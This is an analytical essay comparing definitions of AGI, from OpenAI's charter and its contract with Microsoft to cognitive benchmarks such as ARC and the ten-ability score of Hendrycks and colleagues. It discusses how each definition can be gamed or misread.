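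By the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter on the future of AI, disagreed because people do a number of useful things that the model could not yet do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. A handful of failures cannot refute a claim about "most" work, but they count more heavily against Wikipedia's definition, which requires a machine to match people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

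Cotra thought the argument was not very interesting and proposed a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. This condition is far more extreme than OpenAI's, but it is clear enough that two people who disagree about whether it will be met by 2036 know what they are disagreeing about.

### One system or many

A set of separate programs, one for each job, could pass Nilsson's test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises the same problem for OpenAI's definition in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. He thinks that replacing every job with a separate program would be impressive but would not reflect the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

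The charter's plural "systems" could mean that each system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, or that a collection of specialized systems does so together. OpenAI presumably meant the first, but a company that had only such a collection could still claim to have met the definition.

Asking for one system would not solve the problem. A company could put 900 specialised programs behind a single chat window and add a small program to forward each request to the right one. Customers would see one product, but it could not do a 901st job until somebody built another program.

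OpenAI could have added a condition about new jobs, but that would have made the definition partly cognitive. Marcus recalls, without being certain, that OpenAI once suggested a threshold of 80% of economically valuable work, perhaps following the investor Vinod Khosla. That threshold makes "most" more exact, but separate programs could still together do 80% of the jobs on a list.

Marcus's scenario has not come about in its pure form. The leading AI companies sell general-purpose models that do some of the work of many occupations, which is some evidence that a shared model is the cheaper way to cover many jobs. His is still a good objection to the definition, because a definition of AGI should not depend on which way of building it is cheaper.

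### Work that loses its price

The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024) makes a different objection in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*. Once a machine does some kind of work better than people, that work becomes less economically valuable, and people move on to something else. A thousand years ago, most people farmed, and hardly any of them could have imagined that their descendants would be management consultants and rheumatologists.

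Automating a task can lower its price, and with it the task's share of the value of all work. In a made-up example, people do tasks A and B 100 times each, at $6 for A and $4 for B, so A accounts for $600 of the $1,000 total, or 60%. Then someone builds a machine that does A, and the price of A falls to $0.60. If people buy the same quantities as before, A is now worth $60 of a $460 total, or 13%. The machine no longer does "most" economically valuable work, even though it does A as well as it did at first.

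The drop depends on the quantities staying the same. If the lower price led people to buy ten times as much of A, they would still spend $600 on it and its share would still be 60%. Machine work loses share of the economy only when total spending on it falls relative to spending on everything else. This happened to farming because people did not eat proportionally more grain when it became cheaper.

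An obvious fix is to value every task at the prices of a base year, such as 2018, the year of the charter. Statisticians do the same to remove the effect of inflation. A is then always worth $600, and the machine stays at 60%.

The repair has a problem once people find new work. Suppose customers spend the $540 they saved on a new task, C, which only people can do, buying it 100 times at $5.40 each. C had no price in the base year, so we have to either ignore it or use its first price.

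| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine does A, current prices | $60 | $400 | none | 13% |
| Machine does A, base-year prices | $600 | $400 | none | 60% |
| C appears, current prices | $60 | $400 | $540 | 6% |
| C appears, base-year prices, C ignored | $600 | $400 | none | 60% |
| C appears, base-year prices, C at its first price | $600 | $400 | $540 | 39% |

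If we ignore C, the machine passes a test based on an economy that no longer exists. An older base year makes this worse. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so at that year's prices a fleet of self-driving tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines might well do most economically valuable work, though nobody would call it AGI. If we include C, the machine fails, which seems right, since it can do only one of the three tasks.

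Togelius finds it preposterous that any technology could be better than us at whatever work we invent in response to it. That is a reasonable lesson from the history of machines that each did one job and could not learn another. But a machine that learned new jobs as fast as people do might take over C within weeks, and that history gives little reason to think it couldn't.

Even this machine would fail at current prices. Suppose it does A and C but not B, and the price of C also falls by nine-tenths. Its work is then worth $114 out of $514, or 22%. At roughly what people would charge, $6 for A and $5.40 for C, its share is 74%. The best version of the economic definition therefore uses an up-to-date list of tasks and values each one at what a person would charge to do it. This version still needs a convention for pricing jobs that people have given up, but it avoids Togelius's objection.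 It also gives some weight to learning, because a system can keep a high share over several decades only if it, or the company behind it, keeps mastering new work.

A definition based on the money a system actually earns has no such repair available. OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless chose one.

### The contract with Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which had set up a for-profit arm that year. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The phrase reflected a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Simon Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI was declared early, while Microsoft stood to gain if the declaration came late.

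The Reuters columnist thinks this was probably an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. It became harder as Microsoft invested more. Quartz (2026) reports that the company put in another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

**The $100 billion threshold.** In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported the terms of an undisclosed 2023 agreement. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the agreement as combining wording close to the charter's with a financial condition. Under that condition, which Willison quotes, OpenAI had to have developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

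Some readers took this figure for annual profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* interpreted it that way and concluded that the partnership would last more or less forever. The figure was total profit over time, which is easier to reach but was still far off for a company that did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

The number came from OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns. Anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit. The threshold was the point at which OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it owed them, so it protected them from a declaration of AGI that would cut off Microsoft before they had made their money. This is a sensible term in an investment contract, but it has almost nothing to do with how intelligent the systems are.

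Microsoft and the other early investors gained from the delay. OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI early, and the word "ability" let it argue, before its systems had earned $100 billion, that they were able to. While the two companies were renegotiating, Windows Central described this worry in the headline *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft*.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. The main one was keeping these rights, since a declaration of AGI could no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology.

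A declaration would still have cost Microsoft a lot of money, because OpenAI was paying it about 20% of revenue and those payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. Verification would also end Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that access had not already ended in 2030.

Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, which would have slightly reduced its loss. If we ignore tax and costs, OpenAI would have kept an extra $20 of each $100 of revenue after AGI. Microsoft's share of that $20 was worth $5.40, so it would have been $14.60 worse off. Microsoft therefore still stood to gain from a late declaration of AGI, and OpenAI from an early one.

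The panel could reject a declaration of AGI but could not make one. This suited the incentives, because OpenAI was the company with a reason to declare AGI early. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knew what the panel would look for, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for publishing no clear definition or criteria and for not saying who would sit on the panel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement.

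Late in 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to have treated this as a declaration of AGI under their contract. In February 2026 they confirmed in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

AGI would have stopped OpenAI's payments under Microsoft's terms, and by then a second contract may have given OpenAI another reason to declare it early. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion funding round could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

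On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. Neither company now seems to have any direct contractual gain to make from the other by declaring AGI early or late. A day earlier, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it included neither the charter's definition of AGI nor any other.

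On September 3, 2026, at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was not unreasonable to feel that we were now in the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

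That is a little unfair to Brockman, who presented his claim as a personal belief and left readers to decide. But Siegler is right about the incentives. An early declaration now brings OpenAI publicity and perhaps customers, and no panel has to approve it. If Brockman had said the same thing in January, Microsoft's lawyers would presumably have asked whether he was serious.

Reporters disagreed about what Brockman was claiming. Franzen used the charter's definition, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, explained the remarks with the phrase "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI had published both definitions.

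### Profit as a proxy

Marcus objects that, by the $100 billion threshold, Apple's iPhones would have achieved AGI long ago. One could reply that iPhones fail the other half of the 2023 definition because they are not highly autonomous and do not outperform people at most work. But anyone who makes that reply concedes that the profit condition does not help identify intelligence.

A company's profit is roughly

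profit = customers × (price − cost per customer) − fixed costs.

None of these quantities measures generality. Suppose a company sells a program that only writes software. With 50 million subscribers and a monthly profit of $40 on each, it would make $24 billion a year and pass $100 billion in a little over four years. It could reach that total sooner by buying its main competitor and raising the price.

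A system could also be general without being profitable. A lab might build a system that can learn any job and then give it away. If three labs built such systems in the same year, each would have to cut its price to keep its customers, and most of the benefit would go to the customers, because profit depends on how scarce a product is as well as how useful it is.

The threshold is also open to causal Goodhart. Research on the next model is a large cost, so a lab that cancelled it would make more profit for a while but would be less likely to build AGI.

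The 2023 agreement avoids some of these problems because it refers to the ability to generate profits. A system that its maker gives away could still meet the threshold if it could have earned $100 billion in other circumstances. But accountants can't audit what a system would have earned, so the threshold loses the one clear advantage of a sum of money, that people can agree on whether it has been earned.

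The threshold probably did little damage to research. OpenAI had already taken billions of dollars from investors who expected a return, so it had good reason to seek profit even without a clause about AGI. The harm was mainly to measurement, because OpenAI, whose mission is about intelligence, had agreed to a test that a company could partly pass by selling phones profitably.

### The case for the economic definition

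The weaknesses of defining AGI by profit are not strong objections to defining it by paid work. The case for a definition based on paid work starts from why most people care about AGI. They want to know whether machines will take their jobs, what will happen to wages and taxes, and who will own the machines. These questions become urgent once a system can do most paid work, even if it learns card games slowly. They are not yet urgent if a system can learn anything in ten minutes but costs more to run than the person it would replace.

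4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* goes further. This post by a science blogger replies to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argued in 2025 that general intelligence is an outdated scientific concept, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning objects released. Vallor thinks scientists can explain more by studying separate capabilities. The blogger has a lot of sympathy with this but thinks AGI still makes sense as a kind of product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category either, but everyone knows what one is because it took over a bundle of tasks that offices used to pay many people to do. It changed the secretary's job completely without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI would be a machine that takes over a much larger bundle of tasks.

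If Vallor is right, there may be no single general competence to measure, so the complaint that paid work is a poor proxy for it is much weaker. Critics can still ask whether a system that does today's jobs will be able to do the jobs of ten years from now. Employers have good reason to ask this too, and the question does not depend on believing in general intelligence.

Paying customers are also hard to fool for long. A firm that uses a machine to do its accounts loses money if the accounts are wrong, whereas the judges in the Loebner contest lost nothing if they mistook a program for a person. Customers also bring their own tasks, which the lab cannot train on in advance. This protects against adversarial Goodhart better than most benchmarks do.

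Managers sometimes buy software that their staff never open, and in a boom they may buy it because a competitor did, so first sales are weak evidence that a system can do the work. Contracts that customers renew for several years after letting the previous staff go are much stronger evidence.

Outsiders can also check economic facts without the lab's cooperation. Governments publish figures on wages and employment, and listed companies have to publish accounts. Insurance shows why this matters. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a hurricane or flood. Early bonds had vague conditions, and a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered. The industry has since moved towards triggers anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place.

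When a contract pays an insurer according to wind speed, the payment may not match the insurer's actual losses. Buyers and sellers accept this because they prefer a slightly wrong payment to a lawsuit. The same reasoning supports an economic trigger for AGI in a contract, where the purpose is to divide money without a dispute, but it does not justify treating the trigger as a measurement of intelligence.

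Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed the most ambitious economic test on a podcast in February 2025. He dismissed a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. At that rate the economy would double about every seven years, compared with roughly every 23 at its normal growth of about 3%.

Microsoft stood to lose from an early declaration of AGI when Nadella said this, so he had a reason to want a demanding test. It is still a good test, because no lab can fake the output of the whole world, train a model on it or choose the graders. And if machines did push growth to 10%, whether they were really intelligent would seem of little practical importance.

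However, Marcus's collection of specialised systems could pass this test, and a general system could fail it for years while regulators, unions and cautious managers decided how to use it. Cotra accepts a similar dependence on deployment in the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population because, she argues, companies in the AI industry will automate their own work as soon as they can. Nadella's benchmark also depends on automation in the rest of the economy, and hospitals and building firms are usually slower to adopt it.

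Growth figures also come out long after a lab has decided what to train. A lab that wants to know whether its new model is better at paid work needs a test it can run before customers start using the model.

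## 2019 to 2026: definitions by learning and cognitive ability

Cognitive definitions avoid the problems that prices and contracts cause, but anyone who writes one has to decide what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complained that developers can "buy" skill at a task by building knowledge of it into the system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by training the system on more data. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at anything the developer did not prepare it for. ARC Prize later repeated this complaint.

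His simplest example is a lookup table, a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response stored for the most similar one. Developers can generate unlimited data from a video game, so they can make the program as good at that game as they like, but it will be useless at a different game.

OpenAI Five, a more impressive system, had a similar weakness. It learned the battle game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. It also played a version of the game restricted to 16 of more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

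Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the only goal is a specific task, such as processing invoices. He objects to that measure when a company wants the system to handle work its developers did not foresee, or takes its skill at invoices as a sign that it could.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across some chosen range of tasks. Without the probabilities, his formula is

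intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Skill is the level at which a system counts as having learned the task, and value is how much learning it matters to whoever uses the formula. The other three quantities are amounts of information. S is the shortest computer program that does the task well enough, and H(S) is its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of X, so it is small if X already contains most of the information needed to produce S.

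Priors are what the system knows about the task before training:

priors = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] ÷ H(S).

Experience is the useful information that training provides. At each step, we count only what is new to the system, and we divide the final total by H(S). If a slow learner needs the same information many times, we count it each time.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that practice does not supply. It compares S with the shortest program that would have done perfectly during training:

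generalisation difficulty = H(S | starting system, training program) ÷ H(S).

The office machine from the beginning, which needs 100,000 practice games to learn a new card game, can serve as a worked example. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long, and the machine and a twelve-year-old both start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so priors are 0.2 for each. The child learns the game from 300 bits of experience, which counts as 0.3. The machine misses most of the useful information in each game and needs 20,000 bits, which counts as 20. Generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. If we set value and skill to 1, the child scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the machine scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 20), or about 0.025. They end up playing equally well, but by this measure the child is about 40 times as intelligent at this task.

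If the developers had put a finished card-playing program into the machine, the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would its score.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet hoped researchers would develop approximations. He presented the formula as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition of intelligence.

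The user chooses the tasks and their values, and could choose the occupations on Nilsson's list and their wages. The formula would then measure how efficiently a system learns jobs, which is close to what Nilsson wanted from an educable machine. Chollet's view is therefore compatible with testing machines on paid work, as long as the test accounts for how much preparation the machines had.

An employer may not care how much preparation a skill took. The formula does not count what a surgeon has learned in thirty years of practice, and it seems right that experience alone does not make her more intelligent. Her patients still have good reason to prefer her to a brilliant student. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in questions and answers, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning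 is a sign of intelligence.

### ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical proposal was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is that a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second grid from scratch, with every cell correct, in at most three attempts.

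The puzzles rely only on what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which they think people have from birth or soon after. It includes the assumptions that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, a sense of small numbers, and simple geometry such as inside and outside. Chollet avoided words, pictures of familiar things, and even arrows, because people have to learn what an arrow means.

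This design is meant to hold the formula's denominator fixed. If everyone starts with the same relevant knowledge and sees the same three examples, their priors and experience are equal, so the number of puzzles they solve can serve as a proxy for intelligence.

Test-takers start equal on ARC only if none of them has practised. Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge should not take the test, but a score does not show how much a lab has prepared its model. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a lab from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles. Most ARC puzzles were at least written by hand, so developers had no single puzzle-generating program to copy.

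Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted success at anything else. He compared his hopes for ARC with Allen Newell's earlier hopes for chess and said they might prove just as wrong. He expected that a public competition would expose any shortcut to solving ARC.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. That is uncomfortably similar to how Deep Blue played chess. The organisers also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about the puzzles, so entrants could gradually have tuned their programs to them.

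Scaling up language models, the most obvious way to increase their skill, nevertheless did not produce high scores on ARC-AGI-1 for several years. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score was still only about 34%. The winners of the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with a method that adapted the model to each puzzle as it worked.

Late that year, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000. OpenAI had found a third way to increase skill, by using more computing power during the test. Chollet's 2019 formula does not penalise this because it counts only information, though he had mentioned that researchers might add a measure of computing power. The omission matters because, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports, systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in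 efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules and are harder to solve by brute force. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. Chollet and his colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Participants' performance had no clear relationship with their occupation or their experience with mathematics or programming, which is some evidence that the puzzles do not reward specialist knowledge.

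In May 2025 a released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. People also found the new puzzles harder, but by much less, and solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted. Anyone who had taken the ARC-AGI-1 score as a measure of general reasoning would have expected a far higher score on ARC-AGI-2.

Both scores are too old to be evidence about current models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the next version of the test, which counts the moves a system takes to solve an unfamiliar game, a direct measure of a kind of learning efficiency. The test has now changed twice since 2019, although Chollet's definition has stayed the same. Changing the test is a reasonable response to Goodhart's law, but it makes progress hard to track over the years because scores on different versions cannot be compared.

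### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, rates systems separately for performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they can do. A system such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can therefore rate very high on performance but low on generality.

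A "Competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult at most tasks. An "Expert" AGI must reach the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th, and a "Superhuman" AGI must outperform everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the general-purpose systems of around 2024 as "Emerging", the level below Competent.

The scheme falls between the economic and the cognitive definitions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues wanted the tasks to have real economic, social or artistic value to people, so unpaid work counts. A system does not have to be in use to qualify, because laws or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. General systems also need abilities such as learning new skills, which OpenAI's charter does not mention.

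But Morris and colleagues require a Competent AGI to do well at "most" tasks and, like the charter, don't list the tasks to be counted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, so they propose five levels of generality.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of the cognitive abilities this requires is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people a wide range of mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well.

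The definition covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues assessed OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) with tests adapted from those used for people.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
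| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A test might check whether the system still follows a user's correction in a later session, or remembers the gist of a story after a delay. Both models scored zero on this ability. The deficit matters for paid work as well as for intelligence, because an employee with the same problem would need the same instructions every morning.

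Hendrycks and colleagues exclude "specialized economically valuable know-how" and do not present the score as a prediction of automation. They distinguish human-level AI from economy-level AI. No single person can outperform other people at most economically valuable work, because nobody is a good lawyer, nurse, programmer and accountant at once, so the charter demands more in this respect than the cognitive definition. A system that scores 100% might not know how to do an audit, although it should be able to learn.

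GPT-5's score of 57% is now well out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, with a harness that let it work as an agent, but this was a judgement, not a test result. The definition describes tasks that anyone can try by hand, so others can test newer models without waiting for the original team.

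### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also lists problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties.

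To compare a system with people, testers would give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers should not have seen the tasks, and an independent group should check the results. The testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate the percentage of this sample that the system outperformed on each faculty.

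The result is a profile of ten percentages, which are not combined into a total. Burnell and colleagues think that a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want to investigate further before drawing conclusions.

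Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which raises the share. If scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between every two faculties, it would be one in eleven, or about 9%. Most adults would therefore fail this standard, and a machine that fails it may have abilities no more uneven than theirs.

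The framework is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The shortage of learning tests is a serious gap because learning is the faculty that matters most to Chollet.

### How well do the cognitive definitions stand up?

The economic definition was hard to apply because it was unclear what "most" meant and how to weigh one kind of work against another. A total score for intelligence has a similar problem. A system with full marks for nine of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and zero for memory storage would score 90%, even if it could never remember anything it was told the day before.

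The ordinary mean of the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, allows this much less, and the harmonic mean less still. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averaging over a range of means, from the ordinary to the harmonic. Under this measure, GPT-5's score drops to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

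These figures look more cautious, but they depend heavily on the number used to replace zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If we convert the GPT-5 scores in the table to percentages of full marks and replace the zero with 0.0001%, the geometric mean is about 15%. If we replace it with 1%, the mean is about 39%. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish 0.0001% from 1%.

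Within days of the definition's appearance, the linguist Brett Reynolds proposed another correction in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025). He objects that equal weights count speed as much as memory, even though a system can learn slowly but cannot build on its experience if it retains nothing. He suggests weighting abilities by how central they are to intelligence. Lacking experiments on machines, he bases the weights mainly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people.

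Reynolds's illustrative weights give 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, and 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing. Vision and hearing get 8% each, memory storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, because it is strong in the abilities that gain weight. A system with no memory storage but perfect scores elsewhere would now get 93%, which makes the problem slightly worse.

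This is probably because the weights come from people, nearly all of whom can store memories. Data on people with better and worse memories are little help in understanding a mind with none. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, which could affect any set of weights taken from human tests.

Reynolds's second proposal is more convincing. He points out that a single test cannot distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one, so he would test systems repeatedly and under changed conditions. He would measure whether a system retains what it was taught in earlier sessions, without outside help, and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts.

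A third measure, for the stability of the whole profile, needs some revision because it uses the correlation between a system's ten scores before and after a change in conditions. If every score fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect, so the measure would show no loss.

"Without outside help" is also hard to apply to a machine. A model might keep notes in a file and read them at the start of each session. Reynolds suspects that many such aids only substitute for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An employer can ignore this question if the notes work, so the economic definition is easier to apply here.

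Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-ability definition with 32 others, warns in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that labs can game its benchmarks, that its weights are fairly arbitrary, and that nobody should treat it as a fixed checklist. He signed it because he thinks it is a good start and considers economic definitions worse. He argues that economic definitions mix facts about wages and capital with facts about minds, and draw attention away from what a powerful mind needs.

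A lab could raise the score without making its model more general. GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points for speed, and it might regain some of them by running on faster chips. Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from vision and hearing. Those are real abilities, but a person born deaf would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that this person has only about 90% of a general intelligence.

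A more basic problem is that human categories may not fit machines. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities by how test results vary among people, and results may vary quite differently among machines. Desai and colleagues found a reason to suspect this: benchmarks of different capabilities often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks of the same capability did. Burnell and colleagues themselves think it likely that some human faculties are irrelevant to machines, and that machines have some that people lack.

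Davis's warning about giving human tests to machines also applies here. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) add in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that cognitive tests are often short and well known, so a model may have seen them, or very similar ones, in its training data.

The list of human abilities is still useful. If a machine is going to work among people and replace some of them, it is reasonable to ask whether it has the abilities they rely on. The list is a poor guide only if someone treats it as a complete description of the machine's mind, or assumes that a high score under one heading means what it would mean in a person.

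### From mental abilities to useful work

A high cognitive score may also be a poor guide to whether a system is useful. Hendrycks and colleagues admit this, and Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system should still test it on the work it will do. They see the two kinds of test as complementary. A trial at an insurance office might show that a system mishandles claims, and a cognitive profile might help explain why, for example by showing that it loses track of information over long documents.

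Prunty and colleagues tried to connect cognitive ability to work. They defined 18 mental capabilities, such as kinds of memory and the ability to understand other people, and estimated the level of each in six AI systems from the systems' answers to existing benchmark questions. They then asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work, and combined both sets of results to estimate which tasks would suit which system.

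The employees in different fields gave broadly similar answers, which suggests that much paid work depends on a common core of abilities. This slightly supports the economic definition, because a system that did well across many jobs would presumably have that core. But the employees were describing how people do the work, and machines may do it differently, as they do in chess. The method also shows only how well a system's strengths match what matters in a job, not whether the system is good enough to do the job, so Prunty and colleagues recommend it for deciding what to try out first.

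### Scoring the definitions themselves

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published DAF-AGI, a procedure for comparing rival definitions of AGI. He uses it to assess how suitable each definition would be for deciding in public whether AGI has arrived, for instance when a law or contract depends on the answer. He gives five grades and adds an ungraded review of who wrote the definition, who profits from it and who may change it.

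| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
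| Chollet, with ARC | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The grades favour the cognitive definitions, but they are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says that others still need to repeat the grading. Some of the grades are open to dispute. He marks the charter down for leaving its position on autonomy unstated, though its definition begins with "highly autonomous systems". He gives Chollet a high grade for breadth, though ARC-AGI-1 and 2 consist entirely of grid puzzles and he mentions the criticism that they may measure a talent for such puzzles. A low grade means only that a definition would be hard to use for a public verdict, not that it is wrong about intelligence.

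He then applied the definitions to a claim he considers typical of the time: that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim could hold under the first definition in the table, since whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. It failed under Levels of AGI, the ten-ability definition and Chollet's definition.

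He reached no verdict under the economic definition. A system can beat an adult at many separate tasks without being able to take over most paid work, and he thought that proving it could do so would require evidence that machines had widely replaced workers. Some versions of the definition require only that replacement be feasible, but he doubted that anyone could establish this before employers had tried replacing workers.

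That standard is cautious and would delay the verdict. Nilsson's test avoids the delay by counting only the ability to do a job. Evaluators could also use evidence that falls between a test of separate mental tasks and a count of lost jobs. They could give the system a whole piece of work that someone was paid to do and ask professionals in the field whether they would accept the result.

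## 2025 to 2026: benchmarks built from paid work

### GDPval

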